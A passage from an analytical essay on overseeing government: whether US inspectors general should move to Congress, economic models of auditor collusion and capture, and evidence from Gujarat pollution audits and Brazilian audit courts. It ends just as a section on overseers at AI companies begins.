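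The law also bars the Justice Department's IG from investigating misconduct by the department's lawyers in their legal work. Michael Horowitz, the IG at the time, raised this gap with the Senate in 2021 (*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*).

An IG can also publish findings, and sometimes the most useful one is that a programme works. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) describes a 2023 audit by Chicago's IG of how the city treated people in homeless encampments. Critics had accused the city of clearing the camps improperly. The IG's staff made unannounced visits, interviewed residents and found that the city made reasonable efforts to protect their belongings and did not permanently displace them. Explaining that "You can't hold people accountable in secret," the IG published the report anyway.

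Federal IGs have found publishing riskier. In February 2025 the IG of the US Agency for International Development reported on the harm done by the administration's funding freeze and staff cuts at the agency. President Trump dismissed him the next day. Eichenthal and colleagues call this retaliation, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. Reports can also disappear after the IG responsible for them has left. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages at IG offices. The executive branch can't do that to a GAO report, because GAO runs its own website and Congress has copies.

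### *Bowsher v. Synar* and the limits on Congress's own officers

GAO has no power to make arrests, and the Constitution would probably not let Congress give it any. The leading case, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), concerned a law that set a ceiling for each year's federal deficit and required across-the-board cuts if the government was about to exceed it. The President's and Congress's budget offices jointly estimated the deficit and worked out the cuts. The Comptroller General then reviewed their figures and sent his own report to the President, who had to order the cuts it specified.

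The Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not have this role, because interpreting the law and deciding what cuts it required was executive work, and Congress had kept the power to remove him. The Court reasoned that an officer will tend to obey whoever can remove him, so Congress would in effect have been carrying out its own law.

Five justices signed that opinion, and two more agreed with the result for different reasons, according to FindLaw. Justice White, one of the two dissenters, thought the removal power was too hard to use to matter much. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General, which supports his view. But under the majority's rule, which still stands, an officer whom Congress can remove may not hold executive powers.

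Congress could have let the Comptroller General keep the job by giving up its power to remove him. GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) urged lawmakers to think carefully before changing GAO's relationship with Congress or the President. The following year, Congress gave the job to the President's budget office and left the rules for removing the Comptroller General unchanged.

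An IG who moved to Congress under similar rules would gain a secure post and lose the power to arrest anyone.

### The argument for moving inspectors general

Just Security made the case for the move in late 2025, with GAO as its model. Congress could put the IGs under a single new agency or let GAO coordinate them. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

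1. An IG's work is a kind of legislative inquiry, because it tells Congress how the laws are working.
2. Congress can no longer prevent a President from dismissing IGs who belong to the executive branch.
3. The Constitution allows Congress to create agencies that help it with its own functions.
4. Congress can preserve the IGs' access to agencies by statute.
5. Congress would protect the IGs better than the present arrangement does.
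6. Congress should therefore move the IGs into the legislative branch.

Just Security says less about whether Congress would protect the IGs than about the rest, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Is an IG's work legislative inquiry?

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information and may compel people to supply it. The Senate had been investigating why a former Attorney General failed to prosecute corruption, and his brother had ignored a subpoena. An IG's audits also give Congress information it can use to legislate. If the Agriculture Department's IG reports that a loan programme for farmers is lending to people who don't farm, Congress knows which law to amend.

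Criminal investigations are harder to describe that way, and the Supreme Court has treated IG investigators as part of the agency they investigate. In 1993 an investigator from NASA's IG office interviewed an employee and restricted what his union representative could do during the interview. Federal employees have a right to union representation when a "representative of the agency" questions them and they reasonably fear discipline. In *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Federal Labor Relations Authority*, Stevens (1999), writing for five justices, held that the investigator was NASA's representative.

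Four justices disagreed in *NASA v. FLRA*. Thomas found no basis for treating the investigator as the agency's representative. He pointed out that managers cannot control much of what an IG does, and compared the investigator to an FBI agent, who doesn't represent an agency just because it uses his evidence (Government Executive, 1999).

Just Security replies that a statute created the relationship between an IG and the agency, so Congress could change it. That is a good answer to the NASA case, which was about labour law, but it doesn't remove the constitutional problem with search warrants and arrests.

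Writing for the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts called investigative and prosecutorial powers "quintessentially executive". He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which had accepted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress legislate. The two passages are consistent if an investigation's purpose determines whether it is an executive function. An auditor who gathers facts for a committee is helping Congress, while an agent who gathers evidence to convict a contractor is enforcing the law.

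On that reading, Congress could move the IGs' auditors but not their criminal investigators, at least while the investigators keep their present powers. Just Security accepts that Congress might have to reduce some of the IGs' functions. That would be a considerable loss, because many prosecutions and debarments begin with an IG's investigation. The FBI could take over some of the cases, but it has less reason to spend months on a $60,000 benefit fraud, and it is also part of the executive branch.

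Some of the IGs' enforcement work may be worth giving up anyway. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, argues that "regulatory enforcement" threatens an IG's independence. An IG who helps run an enforcement system is badly placed to judge whether it works. The IG of the Department of Health and Human Services, for example, can bar doctors from federal health programmes.

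### Dismissal and the passage in *Slaughter*

Just Security published its article before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, which has strengthened the claim that Congress can't protect IGs within the executive branch. The claim still isn't certain, because the Court left open what protection Congress may give inferior officers. But for such protection to help a fired IG, Congress would have to enact it, the IG would have to win in court, and the judge would have to be willing to order reinstatement, which Judge Reyes declined to do in 2025.

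*Slaughter* also contains some of the best support for moving the IGs. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". Six justices joined that part of the opinion, and all of them except Justice Thomas also joined the later passage that cites *Buckley* and accepts that not every office Congress creates holds executive power.

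Neither passage settles what Congress could do with inspectors general, because the case was about a regulator and the Supreme Court expressly declined to define the limits of executive power. But GAO has audited the executive branch for Congress since 1921, so an office that did only the same kind of work would be fairly safe constitutionally.

Congress could probably even choose the heads of such an office itself. In *Buckley* the Court objected that Congress had picked most of the voting members of the Federal Election Commission, which enforced election law, but the Court would have let those members investigate and report. *Buckley* (on appointment) and *Bowsher* (on removal) therefore support much the same conclusion, that Congress may closely control an officer whose only job is to inform it.

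In *Slaughter*, Roberts also warns that officials whom Congress shields from the President often become more subservient to Congress. He was criticising independent regulators, but the warning applies at least as well to an IG who depends on Congress for money and a job. Such an IG might readily criticise the President but be less willing to criticise a badly designed programme that the committee's chairman had sponsored.

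### Would access survive the move?

Congress could copy the IGs' right to records into a new statute word for word, but much of what IGs see comes from working inside the agency rather than from that right. Laguarda counts IGs among Congress's most important tools for overseeing the government because they are "hard-wired into the Executive Branch".

An IG also has direct access to the head of the agency. Suppose an IG learns on Tuesday that the department will pay $40 million on Friday to a company suspected of billing for work it never did. She can tell the secretary the same day, and he can hold the payment. An auditor from Congress could give him the same warning, but he might well ask his lawyers before answering, since anything he said could come up at a hearing.

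Agency staff would also have less reason to talk to an IG who worked for Congress. An agency can normally discipline an employee who refuses to answer its own IG's questions. GAO has no comparable power over the people it wants to interview, as it found when military leaders declined to discuss the block on their promotions.

Defenders of the move could answer that auditors could still work inside the agencies. Congress could require each agency to give them desks, read-only accounts and regular meetings with its head. That would work if the President cooperated, but an uncooperative President could have agencies shut off the accounts, as they did with the dismissed IGs' accounts in January 2025. Congress would then have to go to court.

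*Slaughter* gives the government's lawyers a new argument in that lawsuit. Roberts repeated the Court's view that the "discretionary power to seek judicial relief" lies at the core of executive authority. The lawyers could argue that an agency of Congress cannot sue the executive at all. GAO could reply that it sues for records to inform Congress rather than to punish someone who broke the law. That distinction is reasonable, but it would help less in a lawsuit to release money that the President had withheld.

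The case for moving inspectors general to Congress is weakest on access. A statute could preserve their legal right of access, and perhaps their accounts on agency systems, but agency staff would see them as visitors from another branch rather than colleagues, and the President would still control the building.

### Would Congress be a better guardian?

GAO has fared better than the IGs since January 2025, which supports the claim that IGs would be safer under Congress. But moving them would put nearly all federal oversight under Congress. IG offices have more than 14,000 employees, according to Eichenthal and colleagues, or about four times as many as GAO. If the IG offices had been in the legislative branch in 2025, the House committee that tried to halve GAO's budget could have tried to halve theirs in the same bill.

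Partisan majorities could also misuse the IGs. IGs now choose most of their own topics, whereas Congress requests nearly all of GAO's reviews. A committee chairman who could direct an IG's office might send it to look for scandals in an agency run by the other party, and leave it idle when his own party held the White House. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the IGs the same freedom to choose topics that the NAO has, though members used to ordering reports from GAO might not vote for that.

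Critics of the move can also object that Congress already has GAO, which audits the same agencies as the IGs. If both were in the legislative branch, they would have to divide the work more carefully. Having GAO coordinate the IGs would solve part of that problem, but GAO would then be partly reviewing itself when it examined them. It can now examine them as an outsider, as it did in its 2026 report on complaints against them.

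Agencies would still need their own auditors if inspectors general moved to Congress. A secretary who wants to know whether staff in a regional office are stealing won't wait for Congress to investigate. The departments had internal audit units before Congress created inspectors general, and they would almost certainly set them up again.

### Reforms that leave inspectors general in place

Eichenthal and colleagues would keep the IGs inside the executive and protect them better. The article's authors include Lucy Lang, New York State's serving inspector general, who has an obvious interest in the subject but also knows the work. They propose:

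- fixed terms, for IGs and their first deputies, that don't overlap with the term of whoever appoints them
- removal only for cause, with notice to the legislature
- confirmation of both the IG and the first deputy by the legislature
- automatic succession by the confirmed deputy if nobody fills the vacancy in good time
- a bar on punitive budget cuts

The article appeared in May 2026, a month before *Slaughter*, which makes for-cause removal a doubtful remedy for IGs whom the President appoints. Without that protection, a fixed term does little to stop a President from removing an IG early. The rule on budgets would be hard to enforce, because a government can nearly always give another reason for a cut, and a later Congress could repeal it.

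The idea about deputies is stronger. If a President dismissed 17 IGs, 17 Senate-confirmed deputies would be in line to replace them. He could dismiss them too, but he would have to do it openly and then persuade the Senate to accept another set. Mass dismissal would therefore be a poor way to get quieter offices, although an individual IG could still lose their job.

Several of these ideas are about twenty years old. GAO's *Highlights of the Comptroller General's Panel on Federal Oversight* discusses a 2005 bill that would have given IGs fixed terms, limited the grounds for removing them and let them send their budgets to Congress without the agency's approval. Congress has adopted none of these protections under Presidents of either party.

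In a letter of 22 July 2026 that the Project On Government Oversight (2026) published, former federal IGs who had served under Presidents of both parties opposed the bill to abolish CIGIE, the council that sets professional standards, trains staff and arranges for IG offices to review each other's work. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a panel of the council's former leaders recommended reforms to it in September. The speakers acknowledged that the choices involved trade-offs, and one, Mark Greenblatt, admitted that he didn't know the answer.

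### Inspectors general as part of the President's management

The bill to abolish CIGIE would instead move the IGs closer to the White House. It would transfer some of the council's responsibilities to OMB, the White House budget office, according to *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE*, a statement by the ethics group CREW. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) reports that the House Oversight Committee voted to advance the bill in September. Both groups campaign against the bill.

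There is a reasonable case for having IGs work for the President. Voters hold him responsible for waste in the agencies, so he needs people who will find it and look first where he thinks the problem is worst. Britain does something similar, since its Treasury runs the agency that supplies most departments with internal auditors. An IG who worked openly for the President would also have one principal instead of two, and readers would know how to interpret the reports. Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, describes IGs as caught between the executive's priorities and the independence the law gives them.

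But Britain can safely let internal auditors answer to management because the NAO examines every department's accounts from outside and can demand the documents it needs. In Washington, several agencies have refused GAO's requests for the past two years. If the IGs became the President's staff now, Congress would lose its best inside source while its outside auditor is struggling to get answers. The Project On Government Oversight argues in *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* that giving the council's functions to OMB would stifle IGs' reporting to Congress. An IG would hesitate to report that OMB itself had broken the law.

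The case for moving inspectors general to Congress is strong on constitutional grounds but weak on access to agency records, and it applies much better to auditors than to criminal investigators. This suggests splitting the offices. Congress would have auditors based in the large departments, with accounts on the departments' systems and the same protection as GAO staff. The criminal investigators would stay in the executive branch, where they can lawfully search and arrest.

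Splitting auditors from investigators would undo the reform that created modern IGs, which put both under a single official. Auditors who find that 600 people have access to claimants' records can now ask an investigator in the same office to check whether any of those people have sold records. After a split, that request would have to go from one branch of government to another.

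## Collusion and capture: a model and the evidence from audits

Secure tenure, money and access make it easier for an overseer to report what he finds, but he may still decide not to. Economists who study auditing mostly explain such silence by collusion, an open or tacit deal in which an overseer hides what he found in return for a benefit. The benefit could be cash, but in a government office it is more likely to be a better job, a renewed contract or an easy life. Capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the people he oversees. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors are often accused of this.

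Suppose the bookkeeper in the restaurant discovers that the manager buys fish from a cousin at 20 percent above the market price. If the bookkeeper leaves this out of his report because the manager has promised him a raise, he is colluding. But after three years of lunches with the manager, he may sincerely believe the cousin is reliable and good fish costs more. If he leaves it out for that reason, the manager has captured him, perhaps without trying to.

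Collusion and capture need different remedies. The threat of exposure may deter a colluding bookkeeper, because he knows he is hiding something. A captured bookkeeper believes he is reporting honestly, so the owner would do better to move him to another restaurant every few years, or to show the same invoices to someone who has never met the manager. She usually can't tell from the report which problem she has, because both kinds of bookkeeper leave out the fish.

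### Why honesty can cost as much as a bribe

The standard model of collusion comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article the following year. The model has a principal, an agent, and a supervisor who watches the agent. Tirole argued that coalitions inside an organisation can badly damage its efficiency, because supervisors make less effort and less information travels up the hierarchy.

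The agent knows something the principal doesn't. Suppose the restaurant has had a good year, but the owner can't tell a good year from a poor one. The manager reports a poor year and keeps an extra 100. The bookkeeper sees the real figures and can prove them. If the bookkeeper reports them, the owner gets her 100 back, so the manager would pay him up to 100 to confirm that the year was poor.

The owner could outbid the manager by offering the bookkeeper a reward for reporting a good year. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme. But the manager can offer up to 100, so the owner would have to offer 100 too, leaving her no better off than without a bookkeeper. In practice she could probably pay less, since bribery is risky and a manager would be unlikely to hand over everything he stood to gain.

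### An internal auditor and an occasional external one

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) adds a second supervisor to Tirole's model. Shareholders rely on auditors' reports to decide how to reward or punish a company's manager. They have an internal auditor, who costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, and can also pay for an external auditor, who never colludes. Under the best contract, they may use the internal auditor regularly and send in the external one at random.

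If the internal auditor reports a problem, the shareholders can generally believe him, because a manager has no reason to bribe him for a bad report. If he reports that all is well, either it is or the manager has bribed him to say so. Having an external auditor check every clean report would be safe but expensive. Checking some of them at random costs less, and because the internal auditor doesn't know which reports the shareholders will check, he has to weigh the bribe against the chance of exposure.

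That result depends on the cost of external audits. If they were very cheap, the shareholders could use them every time, and if they were very expensive, the shareholders might do better to tolerate some collusion. Auditors are also worth having in this model only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose.

In the model, raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe he can offer, so the shareholders have to spend more to keep the auditor honest. A manager who faces a fine of 30 won't pay an auditor 40 to keep quiet, but one who faces a fine of 300 would. This is a reason to be careful with the common idea of deterring fraud cheaply by checking rarely and punishing heavily. Kofman and Lawarree found that the strongest possible deterrence is not the best policy, even when nothing limits the size of the punishment.

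### How honest an insider has to be

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose an agency has 100 reportable faults. An insider, who knows the agency well, detects 90 of them. An outsider detects 50 and reports 95 percent of those, leaving out a few for lack of space or proof. The outsider reports 47.5 faults on average.

The insider would easily beat the outsider if he reported everything he found, but he may keep some findings quiet. To match the outsider, he has to report 47.5 of his 90 findings, or about 53 percent. If he reports less than that, he is the worse choice, although he knows nearly twice as much.

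The break-even point depends heavily on how much the outsider can see:

| Share of faults the outsider detects | Faults the outsider reports, out of 100 | Share of his findings the insider must report to match |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5 | 32% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 53% |
| 70% | 66.5 | 74% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 95% |

When agencies refuse GAO's requests, GAO moves up this table, towards the row where even a rather timid inspector general is worth more than an outside auditor. Better access for GAO would raise the standard an inspector general has to meet to be worth more.

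The calculation treats all faults as equal, which favours the insider. Suppose that 90 of the 100 faults are minor and ten are serious, and that the insider finds 81 of the minor faults and nine of the serious ones. If he reports only the minor ones, he has reported 90 percent of what he found, far above the 53 percent he needed, but the principal has learned nothing about the serious faults. The outsider would have reported four or five of them. Since managers have the most reason to hide serious faults, a high overall reporting rate is weak evidence that an insider is honest.

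It also leaves out the option of having both. Working alone, an outsider and an insider who reports 53 percent of his findings would each report about 47 or 48 faults. If both were in place and found and reported faults independently, the principal would learn of roughly 72. The gain would be smaller if both missed the same well-hidden faults or if the outsider worked mainly from the insider's files.

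### How often an outsider has to check

The other example concerns how often the outsider must check on the insider. An insider who cares only about money will stay honest if the penalty he expects is at least as large as the bribe:

check rate × detection rate × penalty ≥ bribe

The check rate is the share of the insider's clean reports that an outsider re-examines. The detection rate is the chance that the outsider, when re-examining a report, finds what the insider hid. The penalty is what the insider loses if caught, including his salary and reputation. The bribe is the most the manager would pay him.

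Suppose the outsider's checks detect half of what the insider hides, the penalty is 50 and the bribe is 10. A check then costs a dishonest insider 25 on average, so the outsider has to check 40 percent of the time for the expected penalty to equal the bribe. If the bribe is 20, she has to check 80 percent of the time. If the bribe is above 25, the insider is better off taking it even if she checks every report.

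The effect of a harsher penalty depends on who faces it. Doubling the insider's penalty to 100 would bring the necessary check rate for a bribe of 20 back down to 40 percent. If the manager will pay half of any fine he hopes to avoid, doubling his fine from 20 to 40 instead raises the bribe from 10 to 20 and the check rate from 40 to 80 percent. This slightly exaggerates the problem, because a manager who knows that the outsider may catch him anyway will offer less.

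If each outside audit costs 20, checking at the 40 percent rate costs 8 on average. For that price the principal gets an honest insider who finds 90 percent of the faults, whereas sending the outsider every time would cost 20 and find half of them. The political drawback is that when the checks work, the insider tells the truth and the outsider almost never catches him lying, so a legislator looking for savings could easily conclude that the checks wasted money.

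Brazil's federal government has run random audits on a large scale, though of municipalities rather than other auditors. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in field experiments, a mayor's chance of being audited during one term ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 percent depending on the state. By 2015 the federal audit agency had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. With the detection rate and penalty used above, checks at those rates would deter bribes of only about 2 to 7. Real penalties may be much larger, because the agency publishes its reports online and sends them to local media and legal authorities, and federal police and prosecutors have used its data to build cases.

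### Where the assumptions fail

The most dangerous assumption is that the outsider can find what the insider hid. If she sees only what the insider passes on, her detection rate may be close to zero. With a detection rate of 10 percent and a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is only 5 even if she checks every report, which is too little to deter a bribe of 10. To deter that bribe with the same penalty, her detection rate has to be at least 20 percent.

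An external auditor who retests the internal auditors' sample of benefit payments, for instance, learns only whether they tested those payments correctly. If the internal auditors kept payments to a minister's friend out of the sample, she could retest all of it and find nothing wrong. To have a chance of finding those payments, she has to draw her own sample from the ministry's full records, which requires access to the payment system.

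The 1993 model also assumes that the external auditor never colludes. Kofman and Lawarree dropped that assumption in their later paper on the prisoner's dilemma. Without it, each auditor needs another to watch them, and so on without end. They avoid this problem by having two auditors watch each other.

Suppose the manager has 100 to protect, so he can offer each of two auditors, Anna and Ben, at most 50. If one of them lies and the other tells the truth, the truthful one gets a reward of 60 and the liar suffers a punishment worth 55. Anna's payoffs are then:

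| | Ben tells the truth | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| Anna tells the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Anna lies | −5 | 50 |

Anna and Ben each do better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. They would both be richer if both lied, but neither can trust the other to lie. The principal needs only a reward and a punishment slightly larger than the bribe.

Sending two auditors every time is expensive, so the principal might send Ben only occasionally, after Anna has reported. This is much less effective than it looks. Suppose Anna has taken a bribe of 30, and Ben, who knows he is there to check her, can claim 60 by exposing her. The manager has already spent the 30 and is about to lose 100, so he will pay Ben 60 to keep quiet. Anna can foresee this, so she takes her bribe without much worry.

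According to Kofman and Lawarree, the principal can prevent collusion by sometimes telling the second auditor his position, without letting the manager know whether she did. Always telling the auditors who came first, or never telling them, doesn't work. If Ben, the second auditor, knows his position, he will hold out for a large bribe. Anna, who is first but doesn't know it, is also expensive to bribe. The two bribes can add up to more than the amount the manager is trying to protect.

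A government seems unlikely to run such a scheme. People in Washington know that an inspector general usually reaches a problem before GAO does, and staff of the two offices talk to each other. The paper acknowledges that its mechanism needs auditors who can't communicate, and that collusion becomes likelier when the same people meet repeatedly. It is more practical to have the two overseers answer to different principals, as GAO and the IGs partly do, so that a manager who wants silence has to persuade two offices that have different reasons to report a problem.

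An overseer can also collude by agreeing not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) separate deals to misreport a finding from deals made beforehand, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They show that the principal can sometimes ignore the second kind, depending on how readily supervision produces information. For a public auditor, the second kind may be safer because a suppressed memo may later be found, while a decision not to start an audit looks like a normal choice of priorities.

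Many auditors would refuse a bribe even without the threat of punishment. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who doesn't know whether her auditor is honest. If she pays a reward for refusing bribes, she also pays it to people who would have refused anyway. Suppose she has 100 auditors, five of them dishonest, and each dishonest one costs her 100. Paying all of them 10 to stay honest costs 1,000, while tolerating the five costs 500. The drawback of tolerating them is that managers who know some auditors can be bribed have less to fear from an audit.

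All these models apply only when the principal wants the truth and will punish an overseer for hiding it. An agency head who supervises an inspector general may be the person with something to hide, and a congressional majority may prefer not to know. None of the models covers capture very well either. In the example of the 100 faults, a captured insider would report a smaller share because he no longer sees some of them as faults. The penalty formula does little to prevent this, because he isn't deciding whether to take a bribe.

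### Who chooses and pays the auditor: pollution in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most choose and pay a private firm to do it. The rules looked strict. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

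Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (200 to 300 dollars), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

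- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, compared with the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

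The researchers also had the colleges take readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without the auditors expecting it. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found 59 percent of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings, so the auditors seem to have invented figures that looked compliant without looking too good.

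Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few plants with extremely high readings also account for part of the average fall, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

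Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The firms were responding to who paid them and who checked them. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference, and capture alone can't either, because a firm's general outlook would hardly change from one plant to the next within the same season.

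The experiment probably changed nearly every part of the formula at once. Random assignment reduced the bribe, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The colleges' visits set a check rate of 20 percent, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part contributed, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. A central fund, for instance, achieves little if plants can still choose a friendly auditor. There is some separate evidence for the bonus, since reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when it began. But the bonus began at all of them at once, so this comparison wasn't random.

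All the auditors in Gujarat were outsiders, under both the old and new rules. Being outsiders did not make them honest when the plants chose and paid them. The experiment is good evidence for financial independence and for checking auditors' work, but it did not compare outsiders with insiders. Its effect on pollution also depended on the regulator taking action. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty, which GAO has no power to do.

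### Who appoints the auditor: Brazil's audit courts

The best evidence on appointment comes from Brazil. Each state has an audit court of seven councillors, which reviews the yearly accounts of the state's municipalities. The court can approve the accounts, approve them with reservations or reject them, and a rejection can ruin a mayor's career. The state legislature picks four councillors and the governor picks one, both with few restrictions. The governor also picks the other two, a career auditor and a public prosecutor, each from a list of three names. When a seat is empty, a career auditor whom no politician has appointed fills in.

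The courts assign each municipality's accounts to a councillor by lottery, so councillors cannot choose their cases. Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira (2016) used this lottery in *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* to compare 93 councillors across 22,542 cases from six states over ten years. On average the courts rejected about 25 percent of accounts. In the table, "political" councillors are those the governor or legislature could choose freely, and "career" councillors are the professional auditors and prosecutors.

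| Comparison | Difference in rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Political councillors, compared with all career councillors | 2.3 percentage points lower |
| Political councillors judging a mayor from the party that appointed them, compared with political councillors judging other mayors | 4 points lower |
| Career councillors whom the governor appointed, compared with career substitutes | 3.4 points lower |
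| Political councillors judging a mayor from the party that appointed them, compared with career substitutes | 9.3 points lower |

The average difference between politicians and professionals in how often they rejected accounts is modest. The difference is larger between professionals whom a governor had picked and the substitutes, whom nobody had picked. Political and career councillors rejected accounts at almost the same rate when the substitutes are excluded.

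Governors seem to have favored the more lenient career auditors. Those who later won an appointment had rejected 37 percent of accounts while they were substitutes, compared with 45 percent for those who never won one. Similarly, the American commission that recommends at least three people for Comptroller General can keep unqualified candidates off its list, but the President can still choose the most lenient person on it.

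Brazil's councillors also have very secure tenure, since politicians can't dismiss them and they serve until a mandatory retirement age. The appointing party still made a difference, so secure tenure isn't enough to make an auditor impartial. It protects auditors from later pressure but can't undo a biased appointment. Critics of Eric Ueland's nomination to GAO also worry about bias in the initial choice.

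It is less clear whether the bias comes from collusion or from something closer to capture. If councillors were trading favours, they should have been most lenient where a favour was most valuable, in large municipalities and in accounts that would come out before an election. Hidalgo and colleagues found no such pattern, and the gap between political and career councillors disappeared in larger municipalities. They take this as tentative evidence that training or sympathy matters more than calculation. Many councillors had been politicians and may find a mayor's excuses more convincing.

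The party mix of a court's political councillors also mattered. Where they came from several parties, they were about 8 percentage points less likely than career councillors to reject accounts. On courts with less party variety there was no difference, possibly because career councillors there feared reprisals from a united group of politicians. Professional auditors may need some disagreement among the politicians around them to act independently.

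These results have a weakness that the Gujarat study doesn't, because nobody went back to the municipalities to find out which accounts deserved rejection. The lottery shows that the outcomes of similar cases depended on who judged them, so some decisions were wrong, but it doesn't show that the strictest councillors were right. The comparisons with substitutes also rest on only three of the six states, and the researchers had not planned in advance the comparison that produced the 9.3-point difference.

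In 2010 Brazil passed a law that barred politicians from elected office for eight years after an audit court rejected their accounts. In 2014 prosecutors tried to stop nearly 500 candidates from running, mostly because of rejected accounts. Under the collusion model, this heavier punishment gives a mayor more reason to seek a friendly judgment and to offer more for it. The data end with the accounts for 2009, so they can't show whether this has happened.

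### Comparisons of countries and US states

Experiments and lotteries can show what happens inside one system. Testing whether an audit office's design affects a whole country requires comparing countries, which gives much weaker evidence.

Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, compared the audit institutions of up to 40 countries on their independence, mandate, record of getting recommendations carried out, and organisational model. None of these had a clear effect on fiscal policy, government effectiveness and corruption, or productivity, except that people perceived more corruption in countries whose audit institution is a court.

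Independence may still matter despite this result. With 40 countries, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so a small or moderate benefit could easily go undetected. Legal independence is also a poor guide to what happens in practice, as INTOSAI's survey of audit offices found. The finding about courts is also hard to interpret, because countries with audit courts often share a legal tradition and much else, and a court that exposes more corruption might make people perceive more of it.

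The evidence on tenure comes from American states, whose public auditors have different terms of office. In *The influence of auditor term length and term limits*, Schelker (2012) used states' credit ratings to measure government performance. He found no clear effect from the length of an auditor's term, but states whose auditors faced a binding term limit had significantly better ratings.

*Auditors and Corporate Governance*, an earlier paper by Schelker, found that ratings were lower both early in an auditor's mandate and when the relationship had lasted very long. That would fit capture well, since a new auditor has to learn the job and a long-serving one has become friendly with the people being audited. But the later article found no clear evidence on term length, so I wouldn't rely much on the earlier result. A term limit removes the hope of reappointment and also brings in a successor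 who hasn't examined the accounts before.

A credit rating is only an indirect measure of an auditor's work. It also depends on a state's economy, debts and pension promises, and states that adopt term limits for auditors may be better run in other ways. Still, the result supports the single terms that the heads of GAO and the NAO serve.

*Supreme Audit Institutions and their Contribution to Economic Development* (Mustapha, 2026) reviews studies published between 2015 and 2025 on how audit offices might help an economy through fiscal discipline, less corruption and stronger accountability. These are effects of public audit in general, so they don't show whether an overseer does better inside an organisation or outside it.

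### The comparison nobody in these studies made

None of these studies compares an inside auditor with an outside auditor at the same organisation. The Gujarat experiment varied who chose, paid and checked outside auditors. In Brazil, the councillors sat on the same courts and worked from evidence prepared by the same professional staff, so the lottery compared their judgments rather than their access. The comparisons across countries and states cover national and state auditors, not departments' internal auditors. None of the studies measured how much an insider finds or how much of that he reports, the two shares needed for the 53 percent calculation.

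An experiment could measure auditors' detection and honesty together. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the overseer reports it. A government could place 50 false invoices in the records of each of 100 hospitals, give half of the hospitals an auditor on the staff and the other half a visiting one, and count how many of the invoices the auditors reported to the health ministry. An invoice would be counted only if an auditor both found it and reported it, and that combined result is what the ministry cares about.

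The hospital managers would have to believe that the invoices were real and that they themselves would be blamed for them. Otherwise they would have no reason to pressure the auditors, and the test would measure only how carefully the auditors looked. A convincing test would therefore require deceiving the managers as well as the auditors, and few hospitals would volunteer for that.

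## What the two designs would be at an AI company

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed overseers both inside and outside these companies. Governments have both kinds, but a company differs from a government department in ways that change what an overseer can do.

### Where the comparison with government breaks down

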